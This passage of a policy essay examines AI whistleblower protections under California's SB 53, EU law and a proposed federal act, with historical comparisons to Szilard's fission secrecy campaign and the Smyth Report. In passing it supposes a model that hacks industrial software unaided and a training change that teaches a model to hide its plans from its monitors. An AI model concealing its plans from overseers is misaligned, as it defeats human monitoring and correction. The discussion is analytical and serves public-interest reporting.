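SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law (full text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires AI companies to publish certain information and adds protections for their staff to the state's Labor Code. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and have extra duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed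 the computing threshold. Other companies have probably passed it since then with newer models.

The new protections apply to a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Dana clearly qualifies. A security engineer might, since theft of model weights can be such an incident, but a court may have to decide. Contractors do not qualify. Earlier drafts included them, but late amendments removed them, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had worried about insiders revealing proprietary information. That is a weak reason to exclude contractors, who test many of the models, because the statute protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company.

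The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count. Dana's model worked alone, but somebody presumably has to choose the target, and a company could argue that this is meaningful human oversight. Her report should therefore state exactly how much human help the model had.

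### Dangers that break no law

Commentators disagree about whether SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger that has not yet hurt anyone and that breaks no law. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law protects people mostly after harm has occurred, and its comparison with other industries' laws marks early warnings as "not protected". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the newspaper that he thought the bill applied before or after harm. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treats reports of catastrophic risk and reports of violations as separate categories.

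The statute supports Wiener. Section 1107.1(a) protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's publishing and reporting rules. The first ground doesn't require the company to have broken the law. It doesn't require an injury either, since a catastrophic risk is by definition something that may happen. The newspaper seems to have relied on the statute's list of critical safety incidents, most of which do involve harm already done. But the Labor Code provisions use that list only to define which employees are covered, not to limit what they may report.

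The newspaper's criticism is fairer for employees outside the covered group, who have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, which applies only if they suspect a violation of the law. Even covered employees may hesitate to report. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy objected that they would need a crystal ball to demonstrate the damage. They need only reasonable cause, much less than proof, but an engineer who expects 40 deaths has different rights from one who expects 60, and neither can estimate the number with much confidence.

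SB 53 also makes more conduct illegal by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside evaluators, and to comply with it. Breaking a published safety promise can therefore be a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million. If Dana's company is a large developer and the waived test was part of its framework, any employee may report the waiver to the government. The federal trade secret immunity then also applies, because the report concerns a suspected violation of law.

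The company might reply that it had changed its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so the public might not learn of the change until after the launch. But a large developer must also publish a transparency report by launch that summarises its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Dana's company could hardly claim that the absence of an outside test is a valuable secret when it must disclose this within three weeks.

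Suppose a covered employee reports a dangerous but lawful launch to the state and describes the training method in her report. SB 53 protects her job and overrides her contract, but it doesn't give her immunity from trade secret claims, and the federal immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. On a plain reading, the company could still sue her under federal law. A California court might treat that lawsuit as retaliation, but she would be safer leaving the method out.

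### Where a report can go

A covered employee may report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. The list leaves out the press, outside evaluators and companies whose products are at risk. Dana could not rely on SB 53 if she called the maker of the water-plant software, but she could tell a federal cybersecurity agency, which could then contact the maker.

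A company may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these reports. Because the ban covers enforcement, it also applies to agreements that staff signed before the law existed. SB 53 does not bar contracts that restrict other speech, so it would not by itself have stopped OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements from forbidding public criticism.

Large developers must also run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly and share reports and responses with its officers and directors quarterly, except any whom the report accuses. This gives Dana a route to the board that bypasses her manager. The process is slow, though, and with the launch three weeks away, her first update might come after it. Reporting anonymously may also do little to hide her identity, since few people will have seen any particular test result.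 The statute does not require her to try the internal process first.

An employee who claims retaliation has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. She can also ask a court for a quick order stopping the retaliation. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, as LawAI notes, and that is a negligible amount for a large AI company.

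SB 53 is stricter about secrecy once a report arrives. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety and national security before sharing one with other parts of government. Companies may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An insider could do something similar in her own warning by writing, for example, "I have left out the training method because it is a trade secret," so that readers know roughly what is missing.

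No court ruling or federal statute had overridden SB 53 by early December 2026, but either still could. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that would override such laws for three years. California's first annual summary of employees' reports is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many people have used the law.

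### The European rules

The European Union puts fewer limits on whom an insider may tell. Under its 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, a company cannot win a trade secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The exception has no list of permitted recipients, and "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" cover more than lawbreaking. A separate exception covers freedom of expression, including press freedom.

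Unlike that directive, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects insiders' jobs. It also covers contractors, job applicants and former staff. It applies to breaches of EU law in the fields it lists, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule. An insider may go public if the authorities have not acted within three months, or six in some cases. She may do so at once if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as irreversible damage. She may then lawfully reveal a trade secret if she reasonably believes this is necessary to expose the breach. The directive does not override national rules on classified information.

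Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report infringements of the Act. Requiring a report to concern a breach of law is less of an obstacle here than in American law, because the Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A company that ignores a serious danger may already be breaking the law.

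These rights would do little for Dana in San Francisco. The EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblowing channel, and Ganz and Koch suggest in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that Americans might turn to it if their own government offers no expert alternative. But a European official is not a "federal authority" under SB 53, and the American trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to European officials. An American employee who reported to the AI Office could therefore lose protections she would have had if she had reported to California officials.

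### The proposed federal act

Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) would cover more people than SB 53 and set a lower threshold of danger, with no minimum number of deaths. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or people inside the company with authority to act, and no contract could waive these rights. Someone who loses their job for reporting could win it back with double back pay. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board.

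Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" from it. They argue that the phrase would require an employee to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by citing any cosmetic measure. The problem is real, though perhaps smaller than they suggest, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. They also note that the bill doesn't cover violations of state law or people who work for independent evaluators. They would protect public disclosure when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

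The federal bill protects a "lawful act" of reporting but does not amend the trade secret immunity. Revealing a training method to report a danger that breaks no law might not be a lawful act, so the federal law could have the same gap as SB 53. Congress could close it by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

By early June 2026, S.1792 had seen no action since its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025, according to the tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, considered the amendment the protections' best chance of reaching a vote. Neither version had become law by early December. S.1792 will lapse when the current Congress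 ends in January, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats then take over the majority, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. The change may not hurt the bill's chances, since three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it.

### Sorting a warning, statement by statement

Suppose Dana writes down everything she might tell someone. The table lists eight statements from her draft, each with a version that would be safer to circulate beyond the Attorney General's office. The legal answers are estimates, since a court would look at how the company had treated each fact.

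| Draft statement | Trade secret? | Does it matter to safety? | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The outside test in our safety policy is marked 'waived'." | Very unlikely | Yes, and it may be a violation | Keep it, and cite the published policy |
| "The model broke into this make of control software, unaided, in four hours." | Possibly, before launch | Yes, it is the main point | "An unreleased model can break into important industrial software within hours, without human help." |
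| "It learned to do this through the following training method." | Yes | Rarely | "The ability appeared after a recent change in training." |
| "The model has two trillion parameters." | Probably, if unpublished | Hardly ever | "The model is large enough for SB 53 to apply." |
| "I attach the model weights." | Yes | Only if the company guards them badly | "Far more staff can copy the weights than need to." |
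| "Our first customer will be this company." | Possibly | Only if the customer or the people it serves are at risk | "The first customers include a provider of essential services." |
| "We launch on the 14th." | Possibly, until announced | Yes, it sets the deadline | "The launch is less than a month away." |
| "I attach the logs of the attack." | Parts may be | Yes, as proof, but they are dangerous | "Dated logs exist, and an expert could use them to confirm this." |

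Most of the trade secrets are easy to remove. Nobody needs the parameter count to decide whether to delay a launch, and William Saunders warned the Senate about weak protection of OpenAI's models without disclosing their weights. The logs are a harder case because the main reason to withhold them is that a criminal could use them, but an officer with the right expertise may need to see them. Biologists have developed finer tiers of technical detail for material like this.

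A training method can occasionally be the source of the danger. Suppose a company rewards a model in a way that teaches it to hide its plans from the people monitoring it. Dana could write that "a change in training has made the monitoring unreliable", which discloses the risk without describing the method. A competitor might still guess something from that sentence, and an official might need to know the method to judge whether the claim is right. In that case, she could offer the method separately and in confidence, after getting legal advice on whether the immunity applies.

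Rewording can also weaken a claim. "Within hours" is less persuasive than "in four hours", and a company can dismiss it more easily. Statements that are harmless separately may also reveal confidential information when combined. If the town has only one provider of essential services that buys such models, replacing the customer's name with that description still identifies it. A second reader would help. Dana's lawyer can read the draft in confidence if it concerns a suspected violation, but may not recognise a technical secret. The colleague who would recognise it may work for the manager she is reporting.

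### Test results and a government office to receive them

Companies have a serious objection to the second row of the table. Even a bare test result can reveal the direction of their research. A high score on long, unaided hacking tasks suggests that the company has found a way to train models for long tasks, and rivals may learn which approach to avoid from a low score after a year's work. Two scores a few months apart show how fast the company is progressing. The federal definition of a trade secret includes information with potential economic value, so an unpublished result might well qualify. LawAI adds that a law protecting every public disclosure about advanced models could help hostile groups reproduce a dangerous ability.

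This is a good argument against posting test results online, but a much weaker one against giving them to a regulator in confidence, because the Attorney General does not build models. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk results at launch, so if a model is about to launch, much of the secret will be public within weeks. Companies can fairly answer that governments suffer leaks and break-ins, and that officials sometimes go to work for rivals. Those risks justify short reports and careful handling, but not withholding information about a deadly hazard from the only people with legal power over the company.

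But the Attorney General may not know what to do with a good report. According to LawAI, the office has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and SB 53 does not require it to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from the leading AI companies had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. People who answer such a survey may be warier than their colleagues, but the unanimity is striking. The Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

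LawAI proposes that any federal law create a formal reporting process, either a hotline or a designated government office. It favours an agency used to handling sensitive information about AI security, and suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Such an office could store a training method or an attack log more safely than a general hotline, and its staff could test an insider's claim before anyone acted on it. LawAI suggests that companies would worry less about their secrets if this were the only protected channel. That would be a serious disadvantage for insiders, because a government that favoured a launch could ignore the only office allowed to hear their concerns. Keeping Congress as a second recipient, as S.1792 does, would reduce that risk.

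The office would also need the power to delay a launch or demand the company's records. Dana has three weeks, and without either power, an expert who believes her could do little more than write a memo. Neither SB 53 nor S.1792 provides a power to delay a lawful launch.

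## Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret, 1939–1940

In early 1939 no contract or statute stopped nuclear physicists in Europe and America from publishing their findings about uranium. The only reason for secrecy was that the findings might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard spent more than a year trying to persuade his colleagues that this was enough reason not to publish.

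A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it, releasing energy and more neutrons. This process is called fission. If, on average, more than one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the result is a growing chain reaction that could run a power station or destroy a city. The reaction dies out if the average is below one.

### The letter to Joliot

Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of fission. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, recounts that Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his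 chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected he was after money because he had taken out patents.

When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he was living in the United States without a job. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to tell Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, that fission research should be kept secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

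On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was one of the few that could determine whether fission released more than one neutron. If it did, Szilard explained, someone might be able to build extremely dangerous bombs. Their surviving correspondence shows that the letter was tentative. Physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject but had decided nothing, and Szilard would cable if they reached a decision. He also wrote that Fermi was already doing the experiment and might get the first reliable results.

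Two days later Fermi himself wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his work on fission but, according to Weart, not secrecy. Joliot could reasonably conclude that he had a competitor, and that secrecy was one refugee's private idea. Szilard's warning had given him a reason to hurry, but Szilard had not asked him to do anything definite. Nobody in Paris replied, and when no cable came, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had given up.

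### A partial agreement

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an experiment at Columbia, and Fermi's group soon detected them too. German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued with Fermi for secrecy. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority, who wanted the journal to hold the papers.

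They then learned that Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi said there was now no secret to keep. Szilard answered that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was what mattered. If the Americans kept withholding their results, he argued, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise they could read his results but he could not read theirs. The group left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

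While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends looked for allies. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to his close friend Halban. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure they could do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

The plan won a good deal of support. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, handled so many American physics papers that he could direct almost anyone working on fission neutrons to the organisers. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone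 could keep important results from military experts. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication, but apparently did not post it immediately.

### Why the Paris group published

The French team cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. An American news service had already reported that Richard Roberts of the Carnegie group had observed neutrons. Szilard replied that these were delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect, and asked again whether the French would wait. Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now".

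He gave his reasons in a letter of 19 April. Others were working on the question, and newspapers in France and abroad had clearly explained that fission might release enormous energy. He accepted the idea of an agreement, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the subject.

Weart found further reasons in the team's later recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. If his team lost the race to publish, it might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The proposed pact was unprecedented and, as far as the French knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, so they could hardly believe that everyone would keep to it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have seemed more plausible to them.

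Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, attributes the collapse of the secrecy effort mainly to Joliot's refusal, but Szilard remembered another cause. On a visit to Illinois, Rabi found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and Rabi concluded that the secret was out. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet. Weart adds that Pegram did not know how many people outside France had agreed to cooperate, apparently because the organisers had never given him a full list of their supporters.

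### What publication set off

On 7 April the French team sent *Nature* a second paper, published on 22 April, which estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

The paper's effects in Britain and Germany are fairly well documented. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper prompted official research in both countries. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, however, the Nazis were slow to use the research, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg later attributed their change of mind to concern about an American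 bomb.

Weart says only that the French paper "may" have played a role in the Soviet Union. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* credits Georgy Flerov and L. I. Rusinov with showing independently that a chain reaction was possible, so Soviet physicists might have reached that conclusion without the French paper. There is better evidence that a later paper had an effect. In it, Rudolf Peierls gave a method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material an explosive chain reaction needs. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says Peierls had wondered whether to publish it. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, stressed how important the paper was to their own calculation, which put the critical mass for a bomb at only 10 kilograms.

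Soviet researchers first learned from a 1940 *New York Times* article how far American and German work had advanced, according to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). But in February 1941 Maslov, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, was still trying to get Soviet leaders to start a military programme, despite strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists. The German invasion that June stopped most of the work.

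### The referral committee of 1940

Szilard still thought secrecy was possible after his attempt failed in April 1939. In July he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense". When war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing.

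Szilard hoped that the federal uranium committee, which President Roosevelt had appointed after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein, would organise secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publishing, because they had not yet made their names. In April 1940, at one of the committee's rare meetings, an admiral told the scientists that they could censor themselves.

By then Szilard had asked the *Physical Review* to delay a paper of his own, which showed that a uranium-graphite reactor would probably work. He was also using the paper as a threat, telling Einstein he would publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. The threat is hard to reconcile with his fear of helping Germany, unless he had come to think American inaction was more dangerous.

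In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

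Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already devised a voluntary plan to withhold sensitive papers on fission. As chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, he wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to refer fission papers to his committee before printing them. Its members would circulate each paper by mail, release the harmless ones and show the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission. In April 1946, the army said it wished to loosen the wartime restrictions and make useful research available (APS News, 2024).

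Breit's arrangement resembled Weisskopf's, but Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked. France was collapsing, so the danger was obvious. The request came from a national scientific body, and an author who complied no longer had to fear that a rival in Paris or London would publish first. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed such a procedure.

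### What the graphite measurement may have cost Germany

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured graphite's neutron absorption and found it extremely small. When Szilard suggested keeping this value secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Pegram, who had chosen publication the year before, now asked Fermi to withhold the value, and Fermi did.

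Later that year German scientists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, the rare form of hydrogen in heavy water, but never obtained enough. Weart argues that if Fermi had published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". The published value would at least have given the Germans a reason to check their own. But French and British scientists also treated carbon as an unlikely choice, so the secrecy seems to have misled them too.

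Holloway explains the German failure without relying on graphite. He points out that the German research community was fragmented, and that the Germans never did the fast-neutron research behind the British estimate of how little uranium a bomb needed. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he wanted, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious.

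Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg knew how to make a bomb. Thomas Powers argues that he did and hid it from the regime. Others think he failed to work it out, and Peierls, his former assistant, said he was bad at arithmetic. Holloway also describes an intermediate view, that Heisenberg was not eager enough to solve the problem. If Powers is right, or if Heisenberg lacked the will, a correct value for graphite's neutron absorption would probably have changed little. It would have mattered more if the Germans were trying hard and made a mistake, but they would still have needed pure graphite, a working reactor and a way to extract plutonium, all during a war. Weart's "conceivably" therefore seems about right as a judgment of whether the secrecy affected the German project.

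### What Flerov inferred from silence

Flerov, who had joined the Soviet forces after the German invasion, wanted his country to resume nuclear research. He looked in American journals for new papers on nuclear physics and found none. According to The New York Review of Books, he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

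He may also have noticed that Americans did not respond to the discovery he and Konstantin Petrzhak made in 1940, that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. The blogger Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, a Soviet physicist, as saying that the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. By itself this is weak evidence, since scientists often ignore one another's papers. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when a whole busy field stops publishing.

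The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. In October 1941, Soviet spies had sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence services, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942 after further intelligence, including a report of German work. Flerov's inference was correct, but espionage probably mattered more than his letter.

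Anyone could have inferred from the drop in publications that research was being kept secret. During the war, TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications and noted that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice because so little new research was not secret. Szilard had reasoned in a similar way in January 1939, when he saw a telegram saying that Joliot's experiments were secret and guessed correctly that Joliot was working on fission, although the telegram may have been about something else. In April 1940 he wrote to Joliot that Germany was reportedly blocking publications on uranium and working on it in secret, and suggested that physicists reconsider their own policy.

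A conspicuous silence can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it reveals that somebody considers a subject important, though not what they have found. From the silence, Flerov could infer that there was an American project, but not the graphite value or Turner's route to plutonium. A disclosure that describes a danger only in general terms reveals about as much, but does so deliberately and to people who can act on it. If an AI company has always published its models' hacking scores and then omits one, rivals will notice long before the public does. In that case, concealing that the danger exists protects very little, though withholding the method may still protect a great deal.

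### Szilard's case on the evidence of 1939

Szilard's critics had good reasons to think a bomb unlikely. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating a large quantity of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily, and physicists imagined a bomb that would need tons of natural uranium. Weart agrees with the French that such a bomb was not likely to be built soon. Even Szilard, in a *Memorandum* (1939) dated 23 April, was almost certain only that each fission released about two neutrons, and he expected further experiments to show whether fast neutrons could sustain a chain reaction. Otto Frisch and Peierls did not work out that a few kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb until spring 1940.

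Szilard's case for secrecy did not depend on a bomb being likely. He knew that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent and that war was probably coming. He was asking for a delay, which journals could end by printing the papers later, whereas publication could not be undone. His friends' plan also protected priority by recording when each paper arrived. Judged on the odds alone, his case was sound in February 1939 and became stronger once he had observed the neutrons released by fission.

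The defenders of open science had a better argument, which was that openness lets outsiders correct mistakes. That summer Szilard and Fermi believed they had shown that uranium and water could sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake. Germany's error about carbon remained in an internal report, where no foreign physicist could correct it. Exchanging manuscripts among friendly laboratories would have preserved some of this criticism, but a small group will miss errors that an outsider might catch.

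Szilard had less reason to think that secrecy could last. Germans had discovered fission, newspapers were writing about atomic power, and Soviet physicists were close behind. Joliot was right that an agreement had to include everyone who could do the work. But few laboratories could measure the number of neutrons released in fission, and Weart found that only the groups in Paris and New York were trying to do so in early 1939. A German team might have succeeded within months. Still, war began less than five months after Joliot's last cable, and French and British physicists then stopped publishing on fission anyway.

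## The Smyth Report of 1945 and the Progressive case of 1979

Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, physicist Henry Smyth's history of how government scientists had built the bomb. In 1979 it went to court to stop The Progressive, a small magazine, from publishing an article explaining the hydrogen bomb. Smyth and the magazine's editors both wanted citizens to know enough to judge nuclear policy, but they disagreed about how much technical detail that required.

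### Why the army wanted a public history

Henry DeWolf Smyth chaired Princeton's physics department and consulted for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), he recalled discussing a public report with colleagues in autumn 1943. The project's leaders asked him to write one in March 1944. He worked on it in his Princeton office while guards read detective magazines in the hallway, according to *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025). Nobody could tell him whether the government would ever publish it.

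The report had two groups of supporters with almost opposite reasons. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American war research, wanted the public to have the basic facts. Smyth gave their argument in his preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, writing that citizens are responsible for national policy and need information to make it wisely. He wrote that most citizens could not be expected to understand how a bomb works, but engineers and scientists could, and could explain its implications to everyone else.

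General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to limit what people said. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, a historian's account of how the document came about, explains that some 500,000 people had worked on the bomb and Groves feared many small leaks. Groves's foreword told them that they could discuss whatever was in the report and threatened them with the Espionage Act if they went further. He had learned from a mistake at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, where he had tried to ban all local press coverage. He found that reporters dug up a good deal when told nothing but were usually content with a little information. He also wanted Smyth to name more scientists, because people who felt overlooked might reveal secrets while claiming credit.

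The British disliked the idea of publishing the report but gave way under pressure. President Truman approved its release on 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, and it came out three days later. In September, Princeton University Press printed 60,000 copies, which sold out on the day of publication.

### The rules for what could go in

Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up written rules that spring. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reproduces them. A fact first had to be important to a reasonable understanding of the whole project, or else be of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists. It then had to meet at least one of four further conditions:

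- Competent scientists already generally knew it.
- They could deduce or guess it from what they knew, once they learned that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
- Fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Quist's introduction implies a stricter test, in which a fact had to meet one of the first two of these conditions and one of the last two. But the rules join the two pairs with "or", and Wellerstein reads them that way too. The report left out anything about the actual construction of a bomb, regardless of which conditions it met. Tolman then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph.

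These rules removed whole fields of work. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes a letter in which Smyth told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, that the engineering of the weapon, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry had to come out, while the nuclear physics could stay. Groves reasoned that an ordinary scientist would find the metallurgy and chemistry very hard to reproduce without the project's materials, so a rival would struggle to get this knowledge. Foreign physicists would soon work out the physics for themselves. Hanford, which had consumed about a fifth of the project's resources, got two paragraphs in the report. Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years.

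Graham calls the *Smyth Report* misinformation, because it gave readers the false impression that a few physicists had built the bomb by solving a problem in physics. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel replied that the report was accurate and was meant to show where the limits of secrecy lay. Von Hippel seems right about the individual facts, and Groves admitted in his foreword that military security prevented a full account (Groves and Smyth 1945). But the chapters don't mark their gaps, so an untrained reader could take an outline for a thorough explanation. California's SB 53 now requires AI companies to describe what they redact, as far as safety allows. Smyth could hardly have described his omissions without giving rivals a list of the most important problems.

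The college-laboratory condition suited the atomic bomb because a country that saved a year of laboratory work still had to build reactors and enormous factories. It would be a bad rule for the attack logs of Dana, the hypothetical AI tester. Fifteen good engineers might well rediscover the attack within a year, but a criminal who had the logs could use it the same afternoon with an ordinary computer.

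### What the Soviet project gained

The army's first printing included a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. The Princeton edition, published a month later, omitted it. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found the sentence in the Russian translation, although the translators had mainly used the Princeton text. He concluded that a Soviet expert had studied the report in great detail and that the information was certainly compromised.

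The evidence that the deletion drew Soviet attention to the problem is weak, because the British edition kept the sentence and the translators may have had several versions to work from. The sentence also revealed only that a problem existed. In 1962, Smyth listed its precise cause among the major secrets that his report had not disclosed.

Some contemporaries objected to the report's general picture more than to any detail. They argued that it showed other countries which ways of producing bomb material had worked, and that anyone who pursued those methods would discover the details. Groves thought people would learn the outline from newspapers anyway. Spies had already given the Soviet Union much more. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, according to The New York Review of Books. The report may have been more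 useful to Soviet engineers who were not allowed to see the spies' material. Von Hippel says other countries found it useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves.

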